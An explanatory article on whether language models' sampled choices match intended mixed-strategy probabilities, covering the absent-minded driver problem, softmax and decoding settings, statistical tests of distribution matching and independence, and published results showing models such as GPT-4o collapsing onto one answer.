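# Do a language model's sampled choices match the probabilities it means to act with?

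## Why an agent would randomize, and how a language model makes a choice

A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to actions instead of naming one action, such as taking option A with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3. A language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, one small piece at a time. Developers build agents on such models by describing a situation in the prompt and carrying out whichever action the model's text names. Such an agent may work out that it should follow a mixed strategy, or its instructions may prescribe one. Unless it has a random-number tool, it has to carry out the strategy by generating text. Nothing guarantees that 1,000 calls with the same prompt will name option A about 700 times, or that the choices will be independent from one call to the next.

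The familiar reason to randomize is to keep an opponent from predicting your choice. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose, so in equilibrium each shows heads with probability one half. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gives the examples of random sales, which keep rivals and shoppers from anticipating prices, and random audits, which deter evasion.

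Without an opponent, an agent usually has no reason to randomize. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) points out that a lone agent that forgets nothing never has a strict reason to randomize, because some fixed plan does at least as well as any randomized one. An agent that forgets may do better by randomizing.

### The absent-minded driver

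*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A driver in a bar is planning the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and at either one the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed the other.

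The obvious plan, "continue, then exit", is useless to this driver, since any fixed instruction applies at both exits. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1, so no fixed plan ever gets the driver home. Chance does better. Let p be the probability of continuing, with a fresh draw at each exit. The driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the expected payoff is

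V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. A fair coin gives 1.25, which is only slightly less. The payoff can be rewritten as 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)², so the loss grows with the square of the error, and missing the target by five percentage points lowers the payoff by less than 0.01. Large errors matter much more. If an agent correctly settles on 2/3 but then always takes the likelier action, its actual p is 1 and its payoff is 1, the same as it would have been without randomizing.

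Even with the correct probabilities, the driver's average payoff can fall if the two draws are positively correlated. Suppose the driver makes one draw, with probability 2/3 for "continue", and uses it for both decisions. The trip then ends at the motel with probability 2/3 and in the disastrous area otherwise. The average payoff is 2/3, which is worse than always continuing. If the driver makes two draws, each giving "continue" with probability 2/3, and the correlation between them is ρ, the average payoff is 4/3 − 2ρ/3. The frequency of "continue" is the same for every value of ρ, so it cannot reveal the loss, which reaches half the payoff when ρ = 1.

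Piccione and Rubinstein use "absentmindedness" for a kind of forgetting in which an agent can face the same decision twice on one path without being able to tell the two occasions apart. They prove, following earlier work by Isbell, that without absentmindedness some fixed plan always does at least as well as randomizing. If a decision comes up at most once, the expected payoff is linear in its probabilities, and a linear function reaches its maximum at an endpoint. If it can come up twice, a squared term appears and the best point may lie in between. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three decisions and an expected payoff of p³ + 10p²(1 − p). The best probability p is 20/27, which yields about 1.83, compared with 1 for the best fixed plan.

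Researchers disagree about what the driver should think on reaching an exit. A driver who follows p = 2/3 always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so Piccione and Rubinstein assign probability 3/5 to being at the first. A driver who holds that belief fixed and chooses p anew for the rest of the trip would choose 1/3 instead of 2/3. They present this as a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver's considerations when planning and when acting differ but are not inconsistent.

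In one calculation from that debate, the driver assumes he will follow p = 2/3 at any other exit he visits. Exiting and continuing then each have an expected payoff of 8/5 at the moment of choice, so neither looks like a mistake. A language model that reasons its way to this tie and then breaks it the same way in every call has replaced the best mixed strategy with a fixed plan.

### One draw over plans, or a draw at each decision

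Game theory has separate names for the two methods of randomizing. With a mixed strategy in the strict sense, a player picks a whole plan at random before play starts. With a behavior strategy, the player chooses at random at each information set, meaning each situation the player can tell apart from others (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*, 2013). *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) describes the same contrast in terms of seeds, the inputs from which a deterministic procedure computes random-looking numbers. A mixed policy uses one seed at the start, while a behavioral policy uses a new seed at every decision point.

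The difference doesn't matter for a player with perfect recall, who never forgets past moves or information. Kuhn proved in 1953 that each kind of strategy then has an equivalent of the other kind, which gives every way the game can end the same probability. The conversion uses only conditional probability. In an example from the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), a player first chooses a or b, and after b may have to choose e or f. A draw over plans gives (a, e) probability 1/12, (a, f) 4/12, (b, e) 2/12 and (b, f) 5/12. The two plans with b add up to 7/12, so the player chooses b with that probability. At the later decision, the player remembers choosing b, so only those two plans remain possible, and e gets probability 2/12 divided by 7/12, or 2/7.

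The last step relies on memory, so the driver cannot take it. Fresh draws at p = 2/3 produce "continue, then exit" with probability 2/9. A single draw over the driver's plans never produces it, since every plan repeats one instruction at both exits, so the payoff from a single draw cannot exceed 1. In other situations where a player forgets, the equivalence fails in the opposite direction, because a single draw over plans can coordinate actions at different decisions in ways that separate draws cannot. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, object that such coordination presupposes the memory the player lacks, and they treat behavior strategies as the natural choice for forgetful players. Writers on language models seldom distinguish the terms "mixed strategy" and "behavior strategy". They call any rule that assigns probabilities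 to actions a "mixed strategy", usually meaning one with a fresh draw at each decision.

### Calls without memory

A model called through an API can easily end up in the driver's position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents its Messages API as stateless by default, meaning the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. Nothing in a call without history shows whether the same prompt was sent before. A program would give the model exactly the driver's problem if it sent the same description of a highway exit each time, and made a second call only if the first reply was "continue".

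Copies running side by side raise the same issue. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with a reading in which the decision maker is an organization of many agents who share interests and follow common instructions. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues apply the idea to software that many users run from the same source code. Their example is a recommendation system on people's phones that is out of contact with its developer for a day. Under a fixed plan, every user would see the same content and the developer would learn very little, so each phone should choose at random. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues add the example of safety testing, where evaluators want an agent that cannot distinguish a simulation from the real world. Such an agent must also forget whether it has acted in a simulation before.

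When an agent can remember its past choices, it does better by using that memory than by randomizing. A driver with a notepad would continue once, then exit and collect 4. So without an opponent, an agent has reason to randomize only when privacy, distance or the design of a test keeps the history out of the prompt.

### From logits to an action

Raschka (2026) illustrates text generation with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. A random-number generator draws one token using these probabilities (usually "Berlin"), and the software appends it to the text. The procedure repeats on the longer text until the reply is complete.

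With z_i for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, a positive number set by the operator or the provider, the softmax is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

When only two tokens matter, A and B, the ratio of A's probability to B's is e raised to the power (z_A − z_B)/T. A 70/30 split at T = 1 therefore needs a logit gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. With the same gap, T = 0.5 gives 84/16 and T = 2 gives 60/40. As T approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. Changing the temperature never changes which of the two tokens is more likely, so a model that favors the wrong action will favor it at any temperature.

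The only real randomness in this procedure is the draw of a token, which happens outside the model. The draw follows the probabilities the logits imply, so if the target is 0.7, the model has to compute logits that give 0.7. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, stress that this is harder than it sounds because the draw is over tokens, not actions. For instance, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the probability of that token carries no information about the direction.

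The quantity to compare with the target is the outcome distribution: the probability that one call ends in each action, summed over all the texts that state that action. For a prompt x,

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_{y\ \text{states}\ A}\ \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y runs over complete replies, y_t is the token at position t, and the product multiplies the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each given everything before it. If the model must answer with a single letter, the sum has essentially one term per action, and anyone with access to the logits can read the outcome distribution directly. If the model first writes a reasoning trace, the sum runs over far too many texts to enumerate, and the practical way to estimate it is to call the model many times. When some replies state no valid action, the probabilities of A and B add up to less than 1.

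Reasoning traces also make the final logits hard to interpret. Suppose 70 percent of a model's traces conclude in favor of A and 30 percent in favor of B, and the final letter almost always matches the trace's conclusion. Across many calls, the model will choose A about 70 percent of the time, but in each call the logits just before the final letter will show a probability close to 1 for one option. Gu and colleagues note about their own measurements that logits after a trace describe a distribution conditional on that trace, which may already have determined the answer.

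### Four separate questions

Suppose an agent faces the driver's problem in 300 calls and answers "continue" in all of them. Something has gone wrong, but we can't tell what from the count alone, because at least four things have to work and they can fail separately.

An agent can lose payoff by choosing the wrong mix, even if it samples perfectly. Piccione and Rubinstein show that if the driver insists on a strategy that still looks optimal on reaching an exit, the only candidate is to exit with probability 5/9. An agent that followed this mix exactly would average about 1.19 instead of 1.33. Foster's experiments separate choosing a mix from carrying it out. In one task the model must find its own strategy in a game, and in another the prompt states the probabilities.

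The cleanest way to test whether the outcome distribution equals the chosen mix is to sample at temperature 1 with every token eligible, so that the probabilities are the model's own. A finite number of calls gives only an estimate of the outcome distribution. A distance such as total variation measures the gap between that estimate and the chosen mix, and a statistical test helps determine whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

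Decoding settings, the rules that govern the token draw, can change that distribution. Besides temperature, operators often use top-k, which keeps only the k likeliest tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Gu and colleagues report the recommended settings for Qwen3, a family of open models: temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. If a model answers with one token and matches a 90/10 target exactly, temperature 0.6 sharpens the split to about 97.5/2.5. If top-p is applied next, it discards the less likely token, because the likelier one alone exceeds 0.95, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

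Changing the sampling settings rarely repairs a bad distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a gap of more than 14 between the top two logits in OpenAI's GPT-4o on some targets. Recovering a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2. Gu and colleagues varied temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time and never brought the Qwen3 models' samples into line with the target. Developers also cannot always change these settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 that set any of the three can return an error.

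Draws may not be independent across calls, even when each call starts a fresh conversation and the model can't see its earlier choices. Some text watermarks, which mark a passage as machine-written, use a secret key and the preceding tokens to determine the pseudorandom numbers behind each token draw, as Raschka explains in connection with Claude's watermarking. Under such a scheme, two calls with the same key and the same preceding text could lean toward the same token, which is a reason to test for independence rather than assume it.

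Variation between calls also doesn't prove that a model is sampling with the intended probabilities. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that replies to one prompt can differ between runs even at temperature 0, mainly because the server processes requests in batches of varying size. These differences are unrelated to any target distribution.

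Conversely, a default setting can produce identical draws where an operator expects fresh ones. In vLLM, widely used open-source software for running models, the seed defaults to 0, and vLLM's *Reproducibility* page warns that this keeps results consistent from run to run even at temperatures above 0. A driver whose software restarted at each exit could then make the same "random" choice at both. In that case the driver would finish with 0 or 1 but never 4, even if the model's probabilities were exact.

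## How to test whether choices match a target distribution

To test a sampler, you call the model many times and compare the share of calls that ended in each action with the target probabilities. Total variation distance (TV) condenses the comparison into one number, half the sum of the absolute differences. For observed frequencies p̂ and a target q over k actions,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |\hat p_i - q_i|$$

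Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. With two actions, it is the absolute error in either action's share. If a model chooses A in 80 of 100 calls and the target is 70% A and 30% B, TV is 0.10. If the best and worst payoffs of a decision differ by R, sampling from the wrong distribution changes the expected payoff by at most R times TV.

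A test needs a rule for replies that state no valid action. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) defines "no valid outcome" as an extra outcome with target probability 0, but its evaluations leave such replies out of the frequencies and report how often they occur separately. Leaving them out can bias the result if some actions take longer to reason toward. When Foster capped replies at 16,384 tokens, the cap cut off 285 of 3,024 game replies from the open model Qwen3.8, nearly all in the games with unequal prizes. Foster doubled the cap for that model.

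### Other measures, and what each suits

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) compares both distributions with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a simpler relative of the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, compares p with q directly and can become infinite when one distribution gives an action zero probability and the other doesn't. JS never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, so it suits models that skip some actions. It is harder to interpret than total variation (TV) because, for small errors, it grows with the square of the gap between the distributions. A sampler that always gives the likelier side of a 70/30 coin has a TV of 0.30 and a JS of 0.117. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) reports the same JS for GPT-4o on such a coin, with no variation across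 ten batches of 100 calls.

TV and JS measure a gap without saying whether chance could have produced it. For a finite list of actions, the standard test is the chi-square test, which compares each observed count O with the count E expected under the target:

$$X^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

For the 80/20 result against a 70/30 target, the chi-squared statistic is 100/70 + 100/30, or about 4.8. With two actions, a perfect sampler produces a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. The p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would produce a result at least this extreme, is about 0.03 here. The approximation behind the test fails when expected counts are very small, usually taken to mean below five. For two actions, an exact binomial test, which Foster uses, avoids this problem.

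The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits numbers on a continuous scale, such as prices and waiting times. It measures the largest gap, across all values, between the share of draws at or below a value and the target probability of a draw at or below it. With 1,024 draws, a perfect sampler's gap exceeds roughly 0.042 only 5 percent of the time. The test doesn't suit actions like "left" and "up", which have no natural order, because the result would depend on how they were listed. Gu and colleagues accordingly used chi-square for the digits 0 to 9, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov for a uniform interval and a normal distribution.

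### What a perfect sampler would score

A fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 50 times in 100 flips. The average distance from 50 is about four flips, so a perfect sampler shows an average TV of 0.04. For n draws from a target q, as long as no outcome is too rare, the average is close to

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sqrt{\frac{2\,q_i(1-q_i)}{\pi n}}$$

For ten equally likely digits and 100 draws, this gives 0.12. A measured TV of 0.12 would therefore be normal for a digit sampler but bad for a coin-flip sampler.

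Arabi and colleagues correct for this with excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the average TV of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. They estimate that average by simulation. Foster's benchmark for "exact implementation" works the same way. Over nine target probabilities, a perfect sampler would average an error of 2.5 percentage points with 120 decisions per target and 1.3 points with 480. JS needs the same correction. Misaki and Akiba ran an ordinary random-number generator through their procedure, and with 100 draws its JS averaged 0.0019 on a fair coin and 0.0137 on a target with nine options.

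An excess TV near zero means that the draws look like a perfect sampler's, but a positive value can understate the true distance. For example, a sampler that always picks the likelier side of a 70/30 coin has a true TV of 0.30, but its excess TV over 100 calls is about 0.26, because the correction subtracts noise that this sampler doesn't have. The understatement gets much worse when there are more outcomes than draws. Suppose a target spreads its probability evenly over 100 names and a model uses only 50 of them, evenly. The true TV is 0.50. In 50 draws, a perfect sampler misses so many names that its TV averages 0.61, while the model's averages 0.68, so the excess is less than 0.08.

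### How many calls a test needs

The standard error of an observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the target probability and n is the number of calls. If the target is 70 percent A and 30 percent B, the standard error over 100 calls is 4.6 percentage points, so a perfect sampler will choose A between about 61 and 79 percent of the time in 19 experiments out of 20. A hundred calls are enough to detect a model that always chooses A, but too few to distinguish a good sampler from a mediocre one.

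The number of calls an experiment needs depends on the smallest error it should be able to detect. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 640 calls to tell a true probability of 0.75 from a target of 0.70 with 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With the same target and power, detecting a ten-point error takes about 150 calls, and detecting a two-and-a-half-point error takes about 2,600. Halving the error to be detected roughly quadruples the number of calls needed. With 1,440 replies, Foster's design has about 88 percent power to detect a five-point departure from one half, after allowing for six tests.

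If an action never appears in n calls, the 95 percent upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. For example, an action with probability 1 percent would be absent from 300 calls about 5 percent of the time. So if the absent-minded driver answers "continue" 300 times in a row, the probability of "exit" is almost certainly below about 1 percent, far below the one third it should be. But an action's absence is weak evidence of a mismatch when its target probability is itself 1 percent. Foster used such a target with 120 calls for each commercial model, and in about 30 percent of experiments that size, a perfect sampler would not choose the rare action at all.

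For larger action sets, computer scientists have worked out how the cost grows. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, consider a tester who must distinguish an exact match from a TV of at least ε, with error probability at most δ. The number of draws needed is of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\sqrt{k\,\ln(1/\delta)} + \ln(1/\delta)\right)$$

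With δ held constant, the number of draws needed for the test grows like √k/ε². Estimating the whole distribution to within ε takes on the order of k/ε² draws. Going from 2 actions to 200 multiplies the first number by about 10 and the second by about 100. These rates have unspecified constants, so they help in comparing designs but can't replace a power calculation. The same paper proves that, for a uniform target, comparing the observed TV with a suitable threshold is enough, even with fewer draws than outcomes, when the observed TV is far from the true one.

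A practical user rarely needs an exact match, and no real sampler achieves one. Testing whether a distribution is *close enough* takes more draws than testing for an exact match. According to *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017), a test that accepts small TV errors and rejects large ones needs of order k/log k draws, which for large k is far more than √k. Measuring closeness by a chi-square distance brings the number back to order √k/ε². With two actions, these differences matter little and a confidence interval is enough. If the user can accept errors of five percentage points around a target of 0.7, the whole interval should fall between 0.65 and 0.75.

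### Significance, size and cost

A p-value depends on both the size of the error and the number of calls. A model that chooses A in 72 percent of 10,000 calls against a 70 percent target gets a p-value of about 0.00001, although few users would care about the difference. A model that chooses A in 17 of 20 calls against the same target gets a p-value of about 0.22, although its true probability may well be 85 percent. The American Statistical Association warns in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that statistical significance does not measure the size of an effect or its importance. EpiMonitor's *Growing Concern About Statistical Errors Triggers Statement* lists this among the statement's six principles.

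TV measures the size of an error, but two errors with the same TV can have very different consequences. Gu and colleagues describe a guard who inspects one of four servers on each request, and an attacker who learns the guard's habits and attacks the server inspected least often. The attack succeeds with probability 1 − min p_i, where p_i is the probability that the guard inspects server i. Against a uniform guard, that is 75 percent. Suppose one guard inspects the servers with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and another with 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Both distributions have a TV of 0.25 from uniform, but the attacker succeeds 83 percent of the time against the first guard and every time against the second. In 1,024 calls to each of three Gemini models, Gu and colleagues found attacker success rates from 96.6 to 99.9 percent.

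For an agent with an opponent, this exploitability is usually the more useful number, but it is also biased upward. The attacker in the calculation picks the server that happened to get the fewest inspections, so even a perfect guard looks exploitable. With 1,024 calls the bias is about 1.6 percentage points, but with 100 calls a perfect guard would appear to lose 80 percent of the time. Foster avoids this bias by randomly splitting the replies to each prompt in half, choosing the opponent's best action from one half and computing its payoff on the other. Without an opponent, the natural measure is lost payoff, and small errors may be harmless, as they are for the absent-minded driver.

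### How pooling hides fixed choices

Language models often favor an option because of its label or its place in the list. To offset this, Foster wrote each prompt in 12 variants, combining three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both listing orders. Averaging over the variants cancels these preferences, but it can also make a model with no randomness look like a perfect sampler.

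In one of Foster's games, equilibrium requires a player to choose an action called Top with probability one half. When the base prize was $100, Google's open model Gemma 4, answering without reasoning, chose Top in half of its 480 replies. It chose Top in all 240 replies to the variants that listed Top first and in none of the 240 replies to the others. The pooled TV is therefore 0, but the TV within each variant is 0.50, the highest possible for a target of one half.

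The remedy is to compute the distance within each variant and then average the distances, instead of averaging the choices first. A chi-square test can also check whether the variants share one choice probability. For Gemma 4's 480 replies, the statistic is 480, which is above the 5 percent threshold of about 20. Foster ran this test on 36 combinations of model, role and prizes, with the models answering without reasoning, and it rejected a common probability in 35.

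How much this matters depends on what the opponent knows. An opponent who can see the prompt, or guess its layout, predicts Gemma 4's choice every time. If the software shuffled the options at random and kept the order secret, the same opponent would be right only half the time. The randomness would then come from the shuffling, but pooling the results across variants would make the model itself look random.

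### Testing for independence

A model can match the target share exactly and still be predictable from one call to the next. Suppose the target share for A is 0.70 and the model chooses A exactly seven times in every batch of ten calls. Its chi-square statistic is 0, but independent draws would produce exactly seven A's in a batch only 27 percent of the time, and in ten consecutive batches only about twice in a million.

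One test compares the variance of the counts across batches with the variance expected from independent calls. With m independent calls per batch and probability p of choosing A, the number of A's has variance mp(1 − p), or 2.1 for ten calls at 0.7. A much smaller variance suggests that the model is adjusting its choices to keep the count near the target, which requires some memory of earlier choices. Foster found such overly regular counts when models could see their earlier choices. A much larger variance suggests that identical choices cluster together, or that the probability drifted during the experiment, perhaps because the provider changed something.

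A runs test checks the order of choices within a sequence. If there are two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, and calls are independent, each choice differs from the previous one with probability 2p(1 − p). A 70/30 sampler should therefore switch about 42 times in 100 calls, give or take 5 or 6. More switches than that indicate alternation, and fewer indicate persistence. Autocorrelation covers longer gaps by correlating each choice with the one a fixed number of calls earlier. In 1,024 independent draws, about 95 percent of these correlations should fall within 0.06 of zero. Checking several gaps matters because a pattern that repeats every three calls may not show up between neighboring calls. With more than two unordered actions, it is better to tabulate how often each action follows each possible previous action and apply a chi-square test to the table. Gu and colleagues used both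 autocorrelations and transition counts.

These tests all require calls in a meaningful order, so for calls made in parallel, the tester should instead pair those whose independence matters. For the absent-minded driver, these are the choices at the two exits of one trip. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 between them with 80 percent power takes about 200 pairs, and a correlation of that size would lower the average payoff by 0.13. A shared seed is easier to detect, since it can make entire replies repeat word for word.

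### Reading logits or counting samples

A tester with access to a model's logits can compute the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from samples. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, compared the two approaches on uniform numbers between 0 and 1. They computed the probability of each two-digit answer, from 0.00 to 0.99, as the next completion of a fixed prompt. Separately, they had the model generate numbers in sequence and counted them. The first approach has no sampling error, and the probabilities of all valid answers add up to the chance of getting a valid answer. It worked only for models that exposed their logits in enough detail, which GPT-4 and other closed models did not.

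Logits also help to locate an error. Arabi and colleagues used them to compute a small Qwen model's exact outcome distributions for 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes. The median TV was 0.37, which sampling noise cannot explain because the calculation involved no sampling. Logits are also useful for measuring very small probabilities. Showing by counting that an action has a probability below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 calls in which the action never occurred.

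A tester who reads logits has to add up the probabilities of all the spellings and tokenizations an answer may have. Some providers return only the few most likely tokens, so if an action is missing from the list, the tester knows only an upper bound on its probability. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) handles this by giving a missing token the lowest value on the returned list. If the agent will run with a temperature other than 1 or with top-p, the tester has to apply those settings before comparing the probabilities with the target.

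Logits after a reasoning trace reflect only that trace, so Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off and measured the logits for the first output token. When asked for a uniformly random digit, Qwen3-8B put 66 percent of the probability on one of the ten digits. This method cleanly measures how the model answers immediately, but the model may behave differently when it reasons. To test it with reasoning on, a tester can generate many traces and average the final probabilities. This average estimates the outcome distribution correctly, with no more sampling error than counting answers. But if nearly every trace ends with probabilities close to 0 or 1, averaging is barely more precise than counting.

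### Comparing models and testing as the calls come in

A measured frequency holds only for the system that produced it. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which different serving software changed a model's outputs even though the weights and decoding settings stayed the same. Checking whether an agent still behaves as it did last month requires a two-sample test, which compares two sets of outputs instead of comparing one set with a known target. This takes more calls because both sets have sampling error. Distinguishing a frequency of 0.70 from 0.75 with 80 percent power takes about 1,250 calls per set, compared with 640 in total against a fixed target.

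Recent methods extend such comparisons from a short list of actions to whole texts. *DiFR* (2025) describes one, Model Equality Testing, which needs only samples from the two systems and compares them using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy with a measure of similarity between strings. If two texts count as similar only when they name the same action, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in the actions' probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one reply per prompt from a provider and ranks it against replies from a local copy of the model. If the provider runs the same model, the ranks should be uniformly distributed. *API-TAIL* needs no local replies and scores the provider's replies directly under the model the provider claims to run. These tests can reveal that a provider has swapped the model, but passing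 them doesn't show whether a model's choices match the target, because two identical models can choose actions in the same wrong proportions.

Sequential tests address a different problem, the temptation to keep checking the results and stop as soon as they look significant. A chi-square test guarantees its 5 percent false-alarm rate only for one look at a number of calls chosen in advance. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a replacement that remains valid however often the tester looks. It tracks the odds that the data favor some other distribution over the target. With two actions, and all alternatives equally plausible beforehand, the odds after n calls are

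$$O_n = \frac{1}{(n+1)\,P(\text{count of A} \mid \text{target})}$$

where P is the ordinary binomial probability of the observed count. If the target is correct, the odds do not grow on average, and the probability that they *ever* reach 20 is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore stop and reject the target as soon as they do. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the same threshold rule to monitor deployed models for changes.

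The savings are substantial for large errors. If the target is 70/30 and the model always answers A, the odds pass 20 on the 17th call. In a simulated example from Lindon and Malek with three outcomes and a true TV of 0.10, the test rejected the target after 144 draws. The extra freedom requires more calls when the error is small. If the true probability of A is 0.75, the odds typically need around 1,000 calls to reach 20. The guarantee assumes independent draws, so a sequential test of frequencies cannot replace the tests for independence.

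A tester may also want to choose each prompt based on earlier results, for instance to find the wording or listing order that most distorts a model's choices. An ordinary p-value for the worst prompt found would be too small, because even a perfect sampler will look biased on some prompt if enough are tried. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) provides tests that remain valid under this kind of search and under early stopping.

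## The gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it

The simplest sampling test is to give a model a target distribution in the prompt and have it make a single draw. Jang and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o at temperature 1, with 200 independent calls for each of seven targets. GPT-4o met the one deterministic target ("always output 5") in every call, but on the other six it gave almost the same answer each time.

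| Target | Requested probabilities | Observed frequencies | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 5 or 4 | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Three options | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 1 or 5, never 2, 3 or 4 | 0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0.50 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Five unequal options | 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 to 5, equally likely | 0.20 each | 0.94 on one number | 0.74 |

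GPT-4o's answers did depend on the instructions. When Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities of A and B, its answer changed from A in all 200 calls to B in all 200. When the target allowed only 1 and 5, it never produced a forbidden number. The same prompt requested an even split between the two, but GPT-4o did not produce one.

### Asking for the distribution instead of a draw

Jang and colleagues then compared ten prompts on five targets with at most five options each. Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call. The other two asked for a description of the distribution, either as a list of 20 example draws or as probabilities in JSON. The average TV was between 0.43 and 0.52 for the sampling prompts and 0.03 for both kinds of description. Some of the sampling prompts told GPT-4o how often it had given each answer, named the bias and asked it to compensate, or supplied 20 example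 draws, but this hardly helped.

Even the 0.03 for the JSON probabilities is mostly sampling noise. Jang and colleagues scored these probabilities by drawing 200 samples from the stated distribution with an ordinary random-number generator. With 200 draws, a perfect sampler would average about 0.04 on these targets.

Because the prompt already contained the probabilities, describing them may have taken little more than copying. The comparison is more informative when the model has to work out the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of US opinion, each under 100 personas (one-sentence descriptions of a respondent's race, sex, age, education, income and party). The pooled answers had an average TV of 0.46 from the real survey results. When they instead asked for the population's answers as probabilities, in a single call without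 a persona, the TV fell to 0.22.

The gap remained even when Jang and colleagues matched the personas to the people who had actually answered each question, with a TV of 0.48. Sampling was also less accurate than description on the 25 questions GPT-4o described worst, where its pooled answers had a TV of 0.49 and its descriptions 0.34. For 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls. A real respondent might be just as consistent, so this repetition is not an error in itself, but it means that extra calls add little information about the population.

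An earlier model, GPT-4, showed the same pattern. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared models with human answers to questions about politics, culture and books. The distributions GPT-4 wrote out had an average TV of 0.23 from the human ones. The probabilities it assigned to the answer letters had a TV of 0.55, worse than the 0.36 for assuming all answers are equally likely.

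In an example from *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025), the model has to work out the target probability from a task. A fragment of RNA matches two genes equally well, while 1,000 other fragments have matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B. To mirror the true proportions, the model should assign the fragment to A with probability 0.4. All five models Yang and Zhang tested worked this out but answered B nearly every time.

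### How choices change with the target

Foster's stated-strategy task has no opponent and no payoffs, so the model only has to follow the given probabilities. In each prompt, Foster gave the model two letters and told it to choose one of them, the "named" letter, with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π. Foster used nine values of π, from 1/100 to 99/100, and three letter pairs with no obvious meaning (J and F, K and Q, W and Z). Twelve variants of each prompt balanced the letters and their order, as in Foster's games.

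Foster could turn reasoning off in three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Each model had to reply with a single letter in 480 fresh conversations per value of π, at temperature 1 without top-p or top-k truncation. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model chose the named letter.

| Stated probability | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.8 | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
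| 1 | 0 | 18 | 56 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 65 |
| 25 | 0 | 21 | 69 |
| 33.3 | 0 | 31 | 71 |
| 50 | 75 | 66 | 81 |
| 66.7 | 100 | 89 | 89 |
| 75 | 100 | 89 | 89 |
| 90 | 100 | 89 | 90 |
| 99 | 100 | 97 | 89 |

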